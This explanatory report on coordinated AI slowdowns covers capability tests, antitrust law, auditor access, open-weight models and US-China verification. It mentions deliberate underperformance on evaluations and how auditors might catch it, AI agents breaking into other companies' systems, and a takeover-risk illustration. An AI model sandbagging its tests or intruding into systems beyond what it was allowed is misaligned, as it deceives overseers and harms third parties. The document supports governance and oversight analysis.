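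The group suggests measuring capability with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, supplemented by private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company near the limit could still train its model to do badly on the tests on purpose. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should reveal hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research records for signs of the deception.

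Companies may also dispute each other's test results. OpenAI took 26 days to confirm its suspicion that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Under a joint agreement, competitors might have to hold back their own models because of such a finding, so they would want to see the tests, which OpenAI might not want to share.

If a rule required developers to delay only after an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face, nobody would need a benchmark to recognise the trigger. But such a rule can't prevent the first serious accident, and it gives companies a reason to keep incidents quiet.

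### Competition law

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. A company that decides alone to delay a model has made no agreement, but two companies that promise each other the same delay may have agreed to sell customers a worse product than competition would have produced.

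Good intentions may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that pressure to offer a low price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition made them release models too early would be making a similar argument.

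Within a week of Amodei's essay, on 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products in a federal court in California. According to Huamani, they argue that the leaders' public statements on 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of subscriptions. They also cite the employees' July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier, and they want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even an uncertain case is a serious legal threat.

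The suit's obvious weakness is that companies can hold the same opinion, and even act the same way, without having agreed to. Nothing on the public record shows that the four agreed on a date, a model or a length of delay. The plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down on its own, ask for regulation or seek an exemption. But such a case would get stronger as the companies' plans became more specific.

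Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. The industry seems to have sought a wider exemption than the one Amodei described. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means making it harder for newcomers to compete.

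Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the industry, call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose another way to structure safety talks.

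The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome government guidance. One thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all.

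Several of these experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that a company has described to it. A letter would work best for limited cooperation, such as a shared test for dangerous cyber capability. It would offer much less protection than an exemption because customers could still sue.

A law that required every developer to delay would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a private agreement. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation, arguing that developers had already shown they lack the incentives to keep AI safe. The White House accord asks competitors to meet regularly, but it is voluntary and can't change antitrust law.

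### How an evaluator checks compliance

A company is more likely to keep a costly promise if it knows that its competitors are keeping theirs. Release dates are public, but training and internal use happen on private computers, so somebody has to look inside. The AI Futures Project distinguishes several levels of access:

1. The auditor sees only what the company publishes.
2. The company answers a set list of questions or runs benchmarks for the auditor.
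3. The auditor can use the company's internal systems much as an employee can.
4. The auditor is embedded in the company, working among its staff.
5. The auditor can measure directly what the computers are doing, for example with devices on the network.

Anthropic now gives six people from METR, the non-profit evaluator, employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. An evaluator with this access can see information that the company would never publish for commercial reasons, including unreleased models' test results, and so can notice when the company's public account leaves something out.

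To check a rule that reserved at least 70% of computing power for customers, an evaluator might first list all the chips the company owns or rents, then use internal records to see what work each group of chips did. They would compare the work labelled as serving customers with requests and payments from real customers. They would also trace where the results went, in case a customer has been sending training data back to the developer. Private interviews with staff could reveal projects missing from the records.

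Some rules are much easier to check than others:

| Rule | What an evaluator has to establish | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| No general release before a set date | Whether the public can use the model | Anyone can check |
| No training of frontier models | Whether any chips are being used for training | Fairly easy with internal access |
| A minimum share of computing for customers | Who the work was for and where the results went | Harder, but based on numbers |
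| Only older models may help with AI research | Which model did the work, and whether it counts as AI research | Requires judgement about individual tasks |
| A maximum level of risk | How likely the company is to cause a catastrophe | No reliable method yet |

A ban on releasing models is the easiest rule to check, but it slows capability progress the least. A halt to training is also easy to check and is more restrictive. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a halt with essentially no preparation, and treats it as a stopgap while auditors learn to enforce more flexible rules.

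Evaluators could also help with the antitrust problem. If they told competitors only whether a company had complied, the companies wouldn't need to exchange launch plans or research secrets. Everyone would have to trust the evaluator, so the companies would need to agree on who does the evaluations and who pays for them.

Software could support the evaluator's findings. Some chips can produce a tamper-resistant record of which program they ran, and cryptographic proofs can confirm a fact about a computation without revealing the data. A company would probably have to tamper with its own hardware to defeat these methods. The AI Futures Project thinks such tampering is unlikely and that embedded auditors backed by the government should be enough within one country.

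### Developers outside the agreement and models already published

A voluntary agreement binds only those who join. The accord's six signatories include no Chinese companies, nor do they include Amazon, which made the best American open-weight model available in early December. A developer that didn't join a delay could win customers from those that did, so every member would have a reason to leave as soon as an outsider caught up. A federal law could cover all American developers, but Congress was divided and inactive on AI regulation in September, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

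Amodei wants federal legislation to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas, according to Mowshowitz, who agrees. If a large state required a longer delay than the federal minimum, developers might apply it nationwide to avoid running two launches. Or they might release later only in that state, as some did in the EU.

Developers who agree to delay also can't recall a model whose weights are already public. People don't need the developer's permission to keep running it, connect it to new tools or train it further. Even if every developer stopped tomorrow, criminals who had downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could still use it to write attacks on the Firefox browser.

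Joint delays can still postpone more dangerous models. In October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If closed developers withheld a model with a new hacking ability and open-weight developers kept their pace, defenders would have roughly half a year before anyone could download something similar. They might have longer, because outsiders couldn't train on the withheld model's answers. An agreement that included open-weight developers would remove that time limit, although people could still improve the models already in circulation.

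### The US-China channel and checks between states

Trump and Xi held a three-day summit in Washington in late September. Their governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations more durable.

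Amodei welcomed the channel, which he called an incident reporting hotline. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's computers, a prompt explanation over the hotline might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But neither government promised to delay a model, and neither can use the hotline to check whether the other is training one, because each chooses what to disclose.

Checks between states have to be stronger than checks on a company because a government has more ways to cheat. It controls access to its territory, could open monitoring equipment or interfere with it during manufacture, and could order a company's staff to lie. The law may protect an American whistleblower from retaliation by an employer, but someone who reports a secret state project could go to prison. A government might also have chips that inspectors don't know about, which the AI Futures Project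 calls "dark compute".

For these reasons, the group wants equipment that inspectors from both countries could trust. One option is a network tap, a device that records or measures the data passing between chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while far fewer can answer a customer's question, so a tap could help inspectors tell whether chips are being used for training. The group also suggests converting data centres so that they can only run existing models. Neither method would fully prevent cheating, because a model that only answers questions can still produce training data for later use.

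This equipment must be developed and installed before an agreement can rely on it. Without it, the group says, each country might have to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips. A shutdown would be easier to verify, but it would also interrupt services that businesses and hospitals use.

A long agreement could also become more dangerous to break. Chips would accumulate while companies couldn't use them for research, and both countries could start using them all at once if the agreement collapsed. Capability might then grow faster than if research had never stopped. As a deterrent, the group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both sides would lose their computing capacity if the agreement broke down. Either government would find that threat hard to accept.

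### Slowing down within the American lead

One view is that the United States should slow its own developers for as long as it can stay ahead of China. Amodei's plan is close to this, but it also includes coordination with China. As part of his answer to Chinese competition, he supports three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He thinks good choices can make AI's risks "very small". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, but agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

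Amodei doesn't estimate the total time this could gain. The AI Futures Project puts the limit at about a year because it thinks China would need roughly that long to catch up if American developers stopped. It sees advantages in the US slowing down first, because the government wouldn't need another country's consent, China might follow, and the US could speed up again if China came too close. It also thinks American companies' security is too weak to keep out state hackers, so slowing down while improving it could leave the US with a larger lead in the end.

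The estimate of a year may be too high, because the best Chinese open-weight model in November was only 64 days behind at release. If Chinese developers lost between a third and two thirds of any American delay, as the group's figures imply, a 64-day gap would close in about three to six months:

64 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 96 days

64 ÷ (1 − ⅔) = 192 days

American companies may have a larger lead in private, but these figures suggest that a government planning on a year of delay could run out of time well before the year is up.

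Lifland makes the more basic objection that a year isn't enough. He expects that making the risks very small would take many years, even with AI's help on safety research. An illustration in the group's August proposal assumes a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over if development continues at full speed, and supposes that careful domestic regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the US stays ahead. Nobody can calculate such odds reliably, but if they are roughly right, domestic regulation would still leave a very large risk.

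### Halting first and then negotiating

Lifland wants AI research to stop as soon as possible. A halt would give researchers time and show China that the US was serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to continue, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the US looked for ways to slow China down.

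The AI Futures Project says an agreement that controlled developers in both countries could last for years, and potentially decades, because no competitor would be catching up. Regulators would also have time to try out complicated rules and correct them.

The main difficulty is that the US would use up its lead while it negotiated. If China needs a year to catch up and the talks take nine months, three months remain to install monitoring equipment that doesn't exist at the necessary scale. China would also have a reason to prolong the talks. The US could limit the damage by resuming development at any time, but if it had given up most of its lead, it would have less time to develop AI carefully afterwards. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

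Supporters of a halt can reply that the alternative also allows only limited time. If a year of careful development doesn't make AI safe, the US would face the same negotiation later, when both sides would have more dangerous systems.

### Opposing any deliberate slowdown

The Trump administration wants no general delay. It argues that AI leadership will decide the contest with China, and Superville and Tang report that Trump thinks winning would help to address the risks. The leading country can set standards and use its best models for defence. Officials also suspect the motives of companies that want to slow down together, because those companies are already ahead and a shared limit could protect them from newcomers.

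The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it applies mainly to private agreements, because a public law with independent auditors would give the leading companies much less control over their competitors. The larger problem for opponents is that being first helps only if the winner can control what it has built and keep others from stealing it. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems by then, and a state could steal a model's weights instead of developing the model first.
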